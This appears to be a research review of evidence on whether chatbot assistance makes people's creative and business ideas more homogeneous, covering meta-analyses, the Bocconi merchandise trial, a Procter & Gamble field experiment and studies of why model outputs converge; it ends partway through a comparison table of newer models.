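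Two meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments, found that people who use a chatbot produce more similar ideas on average, but one estimate of the effect is more than twice the other. Holzner and colleagues estimated that diversity fell by 0.86 standard deviations. De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small increase in similarity, which a conference paper on the same set of studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at 0.33 standard deviations.

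Suppose each idea gets a score for its similarity to the rest of its pool, and the scores follow a bell curve. With no effect, half the assisted ideas would score above the unassisted average. About 63% would with an effect of 0.33, and about 81% with an effect of 0.86.

| | Holzner and colleagues | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
|---|---|---|
| Search covered studies up to | May 2025 | early 2026 |
| Studies that measured diversity | 4 | 19 |
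| Effect sizes | 6 | 61 |
| Average narrowing (standard deviations) | 0.86 | 0.33 |

The two estimates probably differ mainly because the larger one comes from so few studies. Its 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so the lower end is close to the other review's average. The six effects also varied greatly. Holzner and colleagues estimate that about 94% of this variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average of the six may not describe a typical experiment.

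The choice of studies also matters. The four studies were Doshi and Hauser's experiment, one on research proposals, one on business ideas, and *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*. The last appears to compare stories by 59 people with stories by 60 models. If so, it compares people with models working alone, and such comparisons can show a large gap, as Terwiesch and colleagues found with product ideas. De Rooij and Biskjaer's inclusion rule excluded such studies.

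That one study cannot explain the whole difference, because the average stayed between 0.66 and 0.95 when Holzner and colleagues removed the effects one at a time. But they left out some evidence that might have lowered it. They excluded experiments in which each person worked both with and without AI. They included the experiment on AI examples only in their analysis of originality, so the increase in diversity it found did not affect the average.

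The estimate of 0.33 is the better guide to the average effect because it draws on far more evidence and shows no sign of publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones. It averages results for stories, visual art, product ideas and uses for paper clips, so a particular innovation task could show much more or much less narrowing.

### Which studies find more narrowing?

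The type of task seems to matter. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more narrowing when people had to solve a defined problem than when they did a very open exercise. Dolan gives improving public transportation as an example of the first and listing creative uses for a paper clip as an example of the second. Narrowing may be greater for defined problems because they have a few obvious good answers, which a chatbot will tend to suggest. Product and strategy tasks are defined problems, so their average may well be higher than 0.33.

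The programming results fit this, since solutions became more similar only on the problems with strict limits. But diversity did not clearly fall in one of Lee and Chung's experiments, which suggests that a task can also be too constrained to show narrowing. If almost everyone gives the same few answers without help, a chatbot cannot make the pool much narrower. Narrowing may be greatest for tasks that leave people plenty of options but have a few answers that a chatbot strongly favors. Nobody has tested this directly by gradually tightening the constraints on the same problem.

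In the car-feature experiment, ideas were least diverse when the chatbot wrote the final version and most diverse when it asked questions or let people chat freely. This is good evidence that the interface matters, because the researchers randomly assigned people to interfaces that all used the same model. The comparison between Doshi and Hauser's two assisted groups suggests that offering more AI ideas makes less difference.

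The evidence about who is most affected is weaker. Holzner and colleagues report an especially large fall in diversity among academic participants (1.26 standard deviations), but this estimate is based on only two effects, one of which apparently compares people with models.

How researchers report similarity can also make a moderate change look dramatic or trivial. The gap of 6% against 100% came from counting unique ideas, whereas average similarity to the center differed by less than 0.04 between assisted and unassisted groups in the short-story and car-feature experiments. The programming study found no significant difference with hand counts but a large one with embeddings. Comparing the direction of effects across experiments, or standardized effects on the same kind of measure, is therefore safer than comparing headline percentages.

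### Outside the laboratory

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small but significant fall in diversity in studies of real-world work, such as essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* is a study of this kind, covering 372,793 applications to four US universities. After ChatGPT's release in 2022, the essays used more varied words, but their ideas became less diverse and their themes less distinctive.

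The researchers could compare periods but not randomly assign applicants to use ChatGPT, so other changes may have contributed. In 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, which may have changed what applicants chose to write about. Personal essays are also very different from product design. This evidence is valuable mainly because the change appears in work people cared about, whereas participants in online experiments have little at stake and may copy an answer.

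### What happens when the chatbot is gone?

If the range of ideas narrows only because people copy the chatbot's answers, the narrowing should stop when they lose access, but it could last longer if the chatbot changes which ideas come to mind.

In one laboratory experiment, people did creative tasks with ChatGPT over five days and were then tested without it on the 7th and 30th days. Their creative performance had improved with ChatGPT but returned to its original level in these tests, while the similarity between different people's work persisted.

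De Rooij and Biskjaer found a similar pattern in the few studies that gave people a new task after they had used AI. They call the evidence preliminary and compare the effect to fixation, in which examples limit what people think of next. Memory could explain part of the effect, since someone who has seen ChatGPT suggest phone chargers all week may propose one on the seventh day without having learned a new way of thinking. Testing people on quite different tasks would help, because remembered answers would be less useful.

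*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* also had everyone work without help in the final round. *Partnering with Generative AI* cites it as evidence that people perform worse on their own after working with AI. That finding is about the quality of people's work, which doesn't have to change along with diversity. In the experiment with tests on the 7th and 30th days, the gain in quality disappeared but people's ideas remained similar.

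## Do chatbot users move toward expert solutions or toward a common template?

People's ideas can become more alike because they are all getting closer to a good answer. If beginners' marketing plans start to resemble what a marketing professor would recommend, the lost variety may have been mostly mistakes. But the beginners may instead have picked up a common template, a mix of ideas that the chatbot suggests to many users. The two cases are hard to tell apart because a chatbot trained on a lot of expert writing will often give answers that sound like an expert's.

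The Bocconi merchandise trial is the largest experiment on this question. ChatGPT moved students' recommendations closer to those of three experts and had no detectable effect on how much ideas varied between students. The researchers did not collect ChatGPT's own answers to the task, so the results cannot show whether students were moving toward the experts or toward ChatGPT.

### How the Bocconi trial worked

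Asirvatham and colleagues ran the trial in autumn 2025 with 1,053 students from 13 classes of the same introductory management course. They randomly assigned each class to one of four groups to test ChatGPT, a short training in causal reasoning, and the two together.

| | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 249 students (3 classes) | 197 students (3 classes) |
| Training | 256 students (3 classes) | 351 students (4 classes) |

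The training was a game with 12 two-option questions about policies in an imaginary city. Through worked examples and feedback, students practiced linking causes to effects in a consistent order, explaining why a cause would have its effect, and saying when a claim would be false. The untrained groups answered the same questions but got no lessons or feedback.

Everyone then read the same description of the university shop and wrote a recommendation of about 180 words. Students in the ChatGPT groups could use GPT-4o, and about nine in ten of them said they had complied with this condition. The description included sales figures (81.3% from the campus store, 8.7% online) and said the shop was already developing products for a more professional and mature audience. A proposal for professional products could therefore come from the description as easily as from ChatGPT or marketing knowledge.

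Twenty master's students, mostly from management programs, rated the recommendations without knowing who had used ChatGPT. They had a two-hour training session and a one-hour refresher. Three of them rated each text, and the score was the average of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for raising awareness among alumni and one for getting them to buy. Under the rubric, a 5 for awareness required several channels aimed at alumni, concrete features such as anniversary collections, and a way to spread the word, such as alumni ambassadors. "Make merchandise available online" was an example of a 1.

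The three experts (a marketing professor, the shop's manager and an alumnus) each wrote a recommendation of about 200 words during an interview, which ensured they did not use a chatbot. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity between each student's text and each expert's.

### Higher scores and more ideas

The table shows the estimated effect of each treatment on its own, adjusted for differences between the groups at the start. The last column shows how much each outcome varied across all students.

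| Outcome | Effect of ChatGPT | Effect of training | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (1 to 5) | +0.86 | −0.11 | 0.84 |
| Number of ideas | +2.25 | +0.35 | 3.17 |
| Similarity to the professor | +0.026 | −0.001 | 0.041 |
| Similarity to the shop manager | +0.028 | −0.002 | 0.045 |
| Similarity to the alumnus | +0.044 | −0.001 | 0.050 |
| Within-person diversity | +0.009 | +0.043 | 0.078 |
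| Between-person diversity | −0.002 | +0.018 | 0.038 |

In a regression with several adjustments, ChatGPT raised scores by 0.86 points, compared with an estimated score of 2.09 (the regression's constant) for students with neither treatment. Without adjustments, the effect was 0.83 points and that group's average was 2.24. By either estimate, ChatGPT raised the average by about one standard deviation, to roughly the level that the rubric calls "moderate".

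Training, by contrast, made students' ideas more varied, both within each recommendation and between students, but it did not raise scores or bring the texts closer to the experts'. Students with both treatments scored about as well as those with ChatGPT alone, and their ideas were about as diverse as those of students with training alone. Access to ChatGPT therefore did not noticeably reduce the variety that came from training.

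In the abstract of a version published by the Centre for Economic Policy Research, Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that neither treatment harms any of the outcomes, which is too strong. The 0.11-point fall in scores with training is small but statistically significant in the adjusted analysis, and failing to detect a fall in diversity does not show that there was none.

### Does resembling an expert mean having an expert's solution?

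Similarity to an expert's text depends on writing as well as ideas. To estimate how much of ChatGPT's effect came from other measured features of the texts, Asirvatham and colleagues first controlled for the quality of the reasoning and the number of ideas, then added diversity, and finally added features of the writing, such as sentence length and grammar.

With all the controls included, the effect on similarity fell to 0.008 for the professor, 0.008 for the manager and 0.016 for the alumnus, each about a third of its original size. The effect on scores fell from 0.86 to 0.36, about two fifths of its original size, though the paper describes it as about half.

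The researchers conclude that ChatGPT improved the substance of the recommendations as well as their presentation. This is plausible, but the controls cannot cleanly separate the two. If ChatGPT gives a student two good extra ideas, controlling for the number of ideas removes part of a real improvement in content. The controls may also miss some features of style, such as stock marketing phrases, and leave their effect in the estimate. The effect of better content could therefore be larger or smaller than the estimate with controls.

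A text can also resemble all three experts' recommendations without matching any of their plans. Suppose the professor recommends a line of office products, the manager a shop at reunions, and the alumnus a network of ambassadors. If a student writes one sentence about each, the text will be fairly similar to every expert's recommendation, although none of the experts suggested splitting the effort. ChatGPT added more than two ideas to the average recommendation and raised similarity to all three experts. This kind of blending would produce that result, but so would better solutions if the experts largely agreed.

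In the trial data, similarity to experts also seems to partly reflect how conventional a student's ideas are. Students whose ideas were further from everyone else's tended to be less similar to all three experts, even with the other controls in place. Each additional standard deviation of distance from other students corresponded to a drop in similarity of 0.024 to 0.034, about as large as ChatGPT's original effect for the professor and the manager. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence of expertise, although conventionality cannot be the main reason ChatGPT raised similarity, because its users' ideas were hardly any closer to those of other students.

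ChatGPT raised the students' average similarity to the professor from about 0.78 to 0.81, but the paper does not report how similar the three experts were to one another. If the manager's similarity to the professor were also 0.81, the assisted students would be as close to the professor as another expert is, but if it were 0.95, they would be much further away. The paper also does not report what score the raters would have given the experts' own recommendations.

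Without those figures, nobody can tell how large the gap between students and experts was or whether it closed. The paper still concludes that language models close the gap between novices and experts. OpenAI's account of the trial, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), has a section headed "AI helped students close an expertise gap". "Narrowed" would be a safer word than "closed". In Bocconi's own account, *Better evaluations with ChatGPT. Critical thinking broadens ideas*, Renda at one point describes ChatGPT more carefully, as helping students "to sound more expert".

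A chatbot can also sound like an expert while following a template. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 study that compared business ideas from a human crowd with ideas that a single researcher obtained from GPT-4. The businesses were meant for a circular economy, in which companies reuse materials instead of throwing them away. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalyzed the ideas with the minimum spanning tree measure, where a higher value means more diversity. The crowd scored 0.415, and GPT-4 scored 0.265 both with and without a prompt to take on the persona of an expert.

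### What the raters rewarded

Raters gave lower scores to recommendations whose ideas were further from those of other students. With all the controls, scores were about 0.29 points lower for each standard deviation of distance. Raters also gave lower scores to texts that explained more fully why a plan would work or when it would fail, both habits that the training taught. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that the rubric penalized unconventional answers, and that this explains why more diverse ideas did not earn higher marks.

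This is probably part of the explanation, since the rubric's examples are essentially a list of standard marketing tactics. The rise in scores therefore doesn't show that students avoided a template.

But the raters may not have disliked originality as such. A recommendation can be far from the others because it is inventive, or because the student misread the task and wrote about selling hoodies to current students. Both would count as distant, but only the misreading would deserve a low score. The word limit may also have affected scores. A student who uses 30 words to explain when a plan would fail has 30 fewer for another sales channel, and the rubric gave credit only for the channel.

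Ratings of novelty would help to distinguish these explanations. The trial's public registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Asirvatham, 2025), listed novelty, feasibility and financial impact among the planned outcomes, each rated from 1 to 5, but the August 2026 paper does not report these ratings. If raters found the distant recommendations novel and feasible but still gave them low scores for awareness and usage, the rubric would probably explain the low scores.

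Raters also agreed more about texts from the ChatGPT groups. The intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between texts, was 0.53 for students with ChatGPT alone and 0.28 for students with neither treatment. The paper suggests that assisted texts were easier to judge because they resembled expert recommendations. The correlation could also have been lower for unassisted texts because nearly all of them deserved about a 2. With so little real variation between texts, even small disagreements between raters would lower the correlation. The higher correlation in the ChatGPT group could then mean that its texts differed more in quality, perhaps because some students used ChatGPT much better than others.

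### How much narrowing could the trial have missed?

The finding on diversity deserves some weight because the researchers compared ideas instead of whole texts. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, extracted the ideas in several runs and translated the Italian ones into English. Within each run, the researchers looked for pairs of ideas with a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, and a language model decided which of these to merge. They then matched ideas across runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs the items in two lists so that their total similarity is as high as possible.

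A similarity of 0.80 or more counted as a match across runs. For scores between 0.60 and 0.80, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the pair separately, and the researchers accepted the match only if both models agreed. GPT-5.2 wrote the final wording of each student's idea. This should remove much of the variation in writing style that can distort embeddings, but it may also have made some unusual ideas sound more ordinary.

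The remaining problem is that the researchers measured each student's distance from all 1,052 others. Only about half of those students had ChatGPT, so the measure would capture only about half of any convergence among ChatGPT users. The estimated effect was −0.002 with a standard error of 0.002, for a 95% interval of about −0.006 to 0.002. Doubling the lower end to correct for this means the true fall in distance could be as large as about 0.012, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations.

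That is close to the average narrowing of 0.33 standard deviations in the larger of the two reviews, by de Rooij and Biskjaer. The trial is therefore compatible both with no narrowing and with roughly that average. It is harder to reconcile with the estimate of 0.86 from Holzner and colleagues. The comparison is approximate because the reviews standardize distances within groups, while the trial's standard deviation covers the whole sample.

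The uncertainty is probably larger than reported, because the researchers assigned only 13 classes to conditions. They calculated standard errors using 50 clusters of students, defined by class, type of high school and whether the survey was in the student's native language. This treats students in the same class as independent if they are in different clusters. The power calculation in the registration treated all 800 planned students as independent.

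The comparison of ChatGPT alone with neither treatment depends on six classes, one from each group in each of three degree programs. There are only eight ways to assign the labels within the programs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value in a permutation test is 12.5%. With all 13 classes, there are 360 ways to assign ChatGPT, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.3%. The effect on scores is so large that differences between classes are unlikely to explain it, but a small effect on diversity could easily go unnoticed.

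An average distance can also hide clusters of popular ideas. The researchers did not sort the ideas into solution categories, so their results cannot show whether ChatGPT users favored a few categories.

Four of the paper's twelve authors had ties to OpenAI, including two current employees. Independent raters and a public registration limit how much these ties could have affected the scores. The team had more freedom in analyzing diversity, because the public part of the registration does not mention the distance between students' ideas. Researchers without a stake in the result could recalculate the distances within each group if they had the extracted ideas.

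### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, that gives a better view of how AI changes the kind of solution people propose. The 791 participants were employees in research and development (R&D) or commercial roles. They spent a day in 2024 on real problems from their own part of the business, such as how to persuade consumers to try a type of product they had never used. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one R&D and one commercial employee. About half had an AI tool based on GPT-4 and an hour of training in how to use it.

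Expert evaluators rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7, without knowing which proposals involved AI. Among employees who worked alone without AI, R&D staff tended to propose more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-oriented ones. With AI, this difference largely disappeared. Dell'Acqua and colleagues graph the two distributions but do not give an average for each profession, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

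"The Cybernetic Teammate" describes the AI-assisted solutions as more balanced, which could mean two different things. Suppose that without AI, four R&D employees all score 6 for technicality and four commercial employees all score 2. With AI, all eight might score 4, or each profession might produce two solutions that score 6 and two that score 2. The average difference between the professions disappears in both cases, but the solutions become more alike only in the first.

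Without AI, pairs' solutions tended to cluster toward either the technical or the commercial end of the scale, perhaps because one partner dominated. With AI, they formed a single cluster. The bimodality coefficient, for which higher values suggest two peaks, fell from 0.564 to 0.482. This is modest evidence that AI drew pairs toward the middle of the scale, because the value without AI was only just above the 0.555 or so that a completely flat distribution would score.

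Two solutions can both fall in the middle of the technicality scale and have nothing else in common, so scoring technicality is a poor substitute for classifying solutions by type. In a note to the 2026 article, the researchers report that AI-assisted solutions also had embeddings more similar to one another, but they do not say by how much. Length may explain some of this similarity. Employees working alone wrote about 380 words without AI and nearly 890 with it, and long proposals are likely to share more standard material.

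An earlier version of the paper, the working paper *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), includes a comparison that the Bocconi trial lacked. The researchers gave GPT-4o the same business problems with no human involved. GPT-4o's solutions were much more alike than the AI-assisted ones, which were more alike than the unassisted ones. The researchers conclude that people shaped the AI's suggestions instead of simply adopting them, and that the assisted solutions remained closer to human solutions than to GPT-4o's.

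The first conclusion is reasonable, but the graph does not support the second. It shows how far solutions lie from the average of their own group, and two groups can have a similar spread but contain completely different solutions. Finding out whether assisted solutions were closer to the human ones or to GPT-4o's would require measuring the distances between the groups, which the 2026 article does not report.

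The evidence on copying is also mixed. Dell'Acqua and colleagues counted how many sentences in each final proposal were at least 90% similar to something the AI had written. Many participants took more than three quarters of their text from the AI, while a smaller number took none. According to the 2025 working paper, participants whose proposals consisted entirely of AI text had entered an average of 23.9 prompts, so keeping the AI's sentences did not mean accepting its first answer. They may have steered the AI toward an idea of their own and let it do the writing, in which case only the wording would come from a template.

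Novices may also be more likely to take the chatbot's solution. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Novices more often copied text, handed over the task and checked the result superficially, while experts more often broke the task into parts, directed the AI and reviewed its work critically. The sample is too small to show how common these habits are. If the pattern holds, novices could end up using the chatbot's answer as a template, while experts use the chatbot to write up their own ideas faster.

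At Procter & Gamble, employees who rarely worked on new products gained about 0.32 standard deviations in quality when they worked alone with AI. They roughly matched the quality of unassisted pairs that included someone who did such work regularly. As with the Bocconi scores, similar quality does not mean that they proposed the same solutions.

### Comparing solution mixes

A more direct test is to compare the mix of solutions from assisted users with the mixes from unassisted people, experts, and the chatbot working alone. Where the experts' solutions differ from the chatbot's, assisted users' solutions should resemble the experts' if users are moving toward expert solutions, and the chatbot's if they are following a template.

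A convenient measure is the total variation distance. For two solution mixes p and q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between their shares:

total variation distance = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of each pool's ideas that fall in category i. The result is the share of one pool's ideas that would have to change category to match the other pool's mix. It is 0 for identical mixes and 100 percentage points for mixes with no category in common. Halving the sum avoids counting each move twice, once in the category the idea leaves and once in the category it enters.

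In an invented example, researchers sort recommendations for the merchandise shop into four categories.

| Solution category | Unassisted | Experts | Chatbot alone | Assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 50% | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| Reunion events | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Professional products | 15% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Alumni ambassadors | 5% | 30% | 10% | 15% |

The distance between unassisted users and experts is (30 + 20 + 25 + 25) / 2 = 50 points. Between assisted users and experts, it is (15 + 0 + 0 + 15) / 2 = 15 points. Researchers who saw this drop but had no chatbot-only answers for comparison might well conclude that the chatbot had taught beginners to think like experts.

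But assisted users are only (5 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 2 = 5 points from the chatbot. The chatbot is 20 points from the experts, so people who copied its answers would reduce their distance to the experts from 50 points to 20. Copying could therefore account for 30 points of the 35-point improvement.

Assisted users propose fewer reunion events and more professional products than unassisted users do, but the chatbot and the experts devote the same shares of their ideas to these categories, so the change could be a move toward either. Only discounts and ambassadors can distinguish the two explanations, because the chatbot and the experts differ on them. Discounts make up 40% of the chatbot's ideas, 20% of the experts' and 35% of assisted users'. For ambassadors, the shares are 10%, 30% and 15%, respectively. In both categories, assisted users are a quarter of the way from the chatbot's share to the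 experts'.

Users could not have produced this remaining quarter by mixing the chatbot's ideas with their usual ones. Unassisted users propose more discounts and fewer ambassadors than the chatbot, so any such mixture would have at least 40% discounts and at most 10% ambassadors. The assisted users must have done something else, such as rejecting weak suggestions or asking better questions. In this example, the chatbot's template explains most of the change, and people's own judgement may explain the rest.

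The test needs enough expert ideas to estimate the expert mix accurately. If the true mix is the one in the table and researchers collect only 20 ideas, the mix they observe will differ from it by about 14 points on average, by chance. That is almost as large as the 15-point distance between assisted users and experts. With 200 ideas, the average error falls to about 5 points. Three experts with seven ideas each would provide 21 ideas, but ideas from the same person are not independent, so the error would be larger than for 21 independent ideas. Interviewing 30 experts would be much more useful than studying three in greater detail.

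Chatbot users could match the experts' overall mix of solutions and still follow a common template. Suppose one expert recommends only professional products, another only ambassadors, and so on, while every assisted user writes a plan with a little of each. The overall shares could be identical even though the experts disagree and the assisted users have all written nearly the same plan. Researchers should therefore also compare how much solutions vary from person to person within each group. If assisted users match the experts' mix but vary much less, they have learned what experts recommend on average but not when to choose one approach over another.

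A similar test could use embeddings to check whether assisted texts are closer to the experts' texts or to the chatbot's, but the chatbot's wording could distort the result.

### Which studies have all four groups?

None of the main experiments on this question reports all four groups.

| Study | Unassisted | Assisted | Chatbot alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bocconi trial | Yes | Yes | No | Three people |
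| Procter & Gamble (2025 working paper) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate group |
| Doshi and Hauser's short stories | Yes | Yes | GPT-4's story ideas | No |
| Circular-economy business ideas | Yes | One researcher | Yes | No |
| Terwiesch and colleagues' student products | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The Bocconi trial would be fairly easy to complete. The paper's appendix reprints the full description of the shop, so researchers with access to the same version of GPT-4o could give it the task several hundred times. They could then recruit more experts and sort all the ideas with one taxonomy. The students' conversations would be even more informative, because they show what ChatGPT suggested to each student and what the student did with it. The trial's researchers invited students to share these conversations, but the paper does not analyze them.

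The Procter & Gamble data may already contain usable versions of all four groups. Employees who regularly develop new products and worked without AI could serve as the experts. Researchers could compare their solutions with those of less experienced colleagues, with and without AI, and with GPT-4o's own solutions. The groups would be small, because 154 people worked alone without AI and they were divided among four business problems. But the comparison wouldn't require another experiment, and it would involve people working on problems their company wanted to solve.

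## Why do chatbot ideas resemble one another, and what widens them?

Ideas from separate chats resemble one another mainly because the chats tend to begin with the same few suggestions. Instructions that give each chat a different starting point can make a model's ideas much more varied, sometimes about as varied as those of an equal number of people. Most of this evidence comes from ideas that models produced on their own, so it is less clear what helps people using a chatbot.

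### Many people, one model

Deng and colleagues explain the resemblance with two mechanisms. The first is a lack of knowledge partitioning, since separate chats all draw on the same merged knowledge, while people each know different things. The second is fixation, which they expect to affect a chat's later ideas as well as a person's.

In Study 1, Deng and colleagues tested for partitioning by comparing first ideas from groups of ten people and groups of ten default sessions (GPT-4o sessions with no special instructions). The people's ideas covered an average of 14.29 of the 28 categories in the fitness taxonomy, and the default sessions' ideas covered 8.71. Any ten ideas cover at least three categories, because every idea has a context, a need and a form.

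The gap also appears outside fitness products. In Study 2b, Terwiesch and colleagues compared people's ideas with a model's in five datasets from four studies, one of them their own. The model's ideas were more alike in every dataset, by an average of 0.090 on cosine similarity (95% interval 0.038 to 0.142). The difference was small when the task was to list unusual uses of objects, but much larger when it was to list the consequences of an imaginary event, where similarity was 0.112 for people's ideas and 0.270 for GPT-4's.

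Merging everyone's knowledge cannot produce this gap by itself. Suppose a fifth of the population would first think of a fitness tracker. A model that reproduced the population's ideas exactly would propose a tracker in a fifth of new chats, and the ideas from ten chats would be about as varied as those from ten people picked at random. The gap appears only if the model proposes popular ideas more often than people do, so something else must be making those ideas more frequent.

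Deng and colleagues suggest that preference training, which uses people's judgements of answers, makes chatbot ideas resemble one another. Because developers combine the judgements of many raters, an idea that a few raters love and the rest dislike will lose to one that almost everybody finds fairly good.

### Which stage of training narrows the ideas?

Preference training may contribute less than this account implies. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, studied two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at several stages of training. These models go through pretraining on a huge amount of text, then instruction tuning, which teaches them from examples to answer requests, and then preference training.

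The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests. For most requests, the average similarity between answers was already above 0.7 after instruction tuning, and later training stages raised it only modestly.

Fortier and colleagues then instruction-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, themselves. They added 30 metaphors to the training examples to teach the model a format, but none was about the topics they planned to test. The model still favored certain metaphors, such as comparing time to a river.

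In another version, the researchers added one food metaphor for each test topic, such as time as a sandwich. The model adopted none of them, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river. When the researchers instead added the metaphor the model already used most, its share rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. The model did start using the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times.

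They conclude that instruction tuning mostly reveals and amplifies preferences that a model acquired in pretraining. The evidence is good for metaphors from a small model, but product ideas could behave differently. It also doesn't explain why models favor certain answers, because how often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text did not predict this on its own. If the conclusion holds more widely, changing preference training alone would not make chatbots' ideas much more varied.

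### Do early ideas hold back later ones?

A model generates each word based on the whole conversation so far. If the first of ten fitness product ideas is a smart device that tracks progress, sensors and tracking become more likely in the next nine.

In Study 1, people added 1.020 new categories per additional idea and default sessions added 1.023, out of a possible 3. Deng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people and GPT-4o fixate to a similar degree.

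The equal rates are weak evidence that early ideas constrain later ones, because someone who drew ten ideas at random, with no memory of the earlier ones, would also repeat categories. It is more useful to compare ten ideas from one chat with one idea from each of ten chats. The ten ideas from one default session covered roughly 12 categories (three with the first idea and about one more with each of the rest), while the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 8.71. One person's ten ideas also covered roughly 12 categories, but the first ideas from ten people covered more, at 14.29.

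The same thing happened with products for students. Diversity (one minus the average pairwise similarity) was 0.452 when Terwiesch and colleagues took one idea from each of 100 new GPT-4o sessions, and 0.679 when they sampled 100 ideas from sessions that had each produced a long list. A model can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions when they are in its context, and this seems to outweigh any fixation on them. Asking one chat for more ideas is therefore likely to add more variety than opening a new one.

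It also means that users who stop at the first suggestion get the least varied part of what the model can produce.

### From similar suggestions to similar users

Similar chatbot suggestions lead to similar final ideas only if people ask for much the same thing and stay close to the suggestions they get. The evidence for these conditions varies in strength.

The best evidence concerns anchoring, the tendency to stay near a starting point. Doshi and Hauser tested this directly on people in a randomized experiment and found that assisted writers stayed near GPT-4's ideas, although the task was writing fiction.

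The evidence on whether similar prompts lead to similar ideas is only observational. Participants typed similar prompts in the toy experiment, as Knowledge at Wharton reports, and in the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, but neither experiment randomly assigned people to use different wording, so it is unclear how much of the resemblance among ideas came from the prompts. The evidence on accepting the chatbot's first answer, such as that from the model-led group in the car-feature experiment, is similarly limited, because people who accept the first answer may differ from those who don't.

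The explanations involving merged knowledge and training rest entirely on ideas that models generated on their own. Study 1 shows that people who open separate chats will probably see similar first suggestions, but because no one in the study used a chatbot, it doesn't show how many people will use those suggestions.

### Would it help to use different chatbots?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different chatbots may not make people's ideas more varied, because different models also give similar answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

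*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) shows that those similarities are hard to interpret. They look very high next to the figure Jiang and colleagues gave for comparison, which was about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that their similarity was typically 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models is therefore about what one would expect if their ideas always differed.

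Some of the resemblance remains after this correction. Pairs of answers in the original data exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river, but people might also choose rivers very often. The researchers ran a small pilot to find out, then discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

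*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave 102 people and 22 models three creativity tests: finding uses for objects, writing a chain of associated words, and listing ten unrelated words. The main analysis used one model from each of seven companies, so that closely related models could not drive the result. The models' answers were still more alike than the people's. Answers to these tests are short and have a fixed format, which leaves less room for a shared writing style to inflate the similarity. The study is good evidence that switching between different companies' models does not replace the variety of a human group, although seven models is a small sample.

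Pooling ideas from different models worked better for student products. In Study 3a, Terwiesch and colleagues took 25 ideas from each of GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.0 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The pool's diversity was 0.763, compared with 0.773 for the students' ideas, and the difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published averages, two ideas from different companies' models were about 0.77 apart, about as far apart as two student ideas.

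The result may have been better because these ideas came from long lists, so the models had to go beyond their first suggestions. Different models' obvious ideas may overlap more than their later ones. If so, users who take one suggestion from each of several chatbots would gain less than the pool did.

GPT-4 Turbo alone produced nearly as much diversity as the pool, scoring 0.756, only 0.007 less than the pool. Pooling mainly protects against choosing a poor model, since the four pooled models averaged about 0.74 individually and one model outside the pool scored below 0.5.

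### Are newer models more varied?

Study 3a and the work by Deng and colleagues seem to have opposite results. In Study 3a, the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scored 0.585 without examples, and nearly every later model scored higher. Terwiesch and colleagues conclude that models are improving, though none matched the students.

Even within that group, release date was a poor predictor of score. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, scored 0.680, and GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 0.679. o3-mini, released in January 2025, had the lowest score (0.495) and produced many desk organizers. The newest model in the comparison dates from February 2025, so the apparent trend is weak evidence about models from 2026.

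Deng and colleagues repeated their studies with two later models, gpt-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the default sessions.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | gpt-5.6-sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories in ten first ideas | 8.71 | 9.14 | 4.22 | 14.29 |
| Category combinations in all ideas | 89 | 63 | 68 | 208 |
| Unique concepts (embeddings) | 47.8% | 56.1% | 36.6% | 98.8% |
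| Distance from the center (embeddings) | 6.9 | 8.1 | 7.6 | 11.6 |

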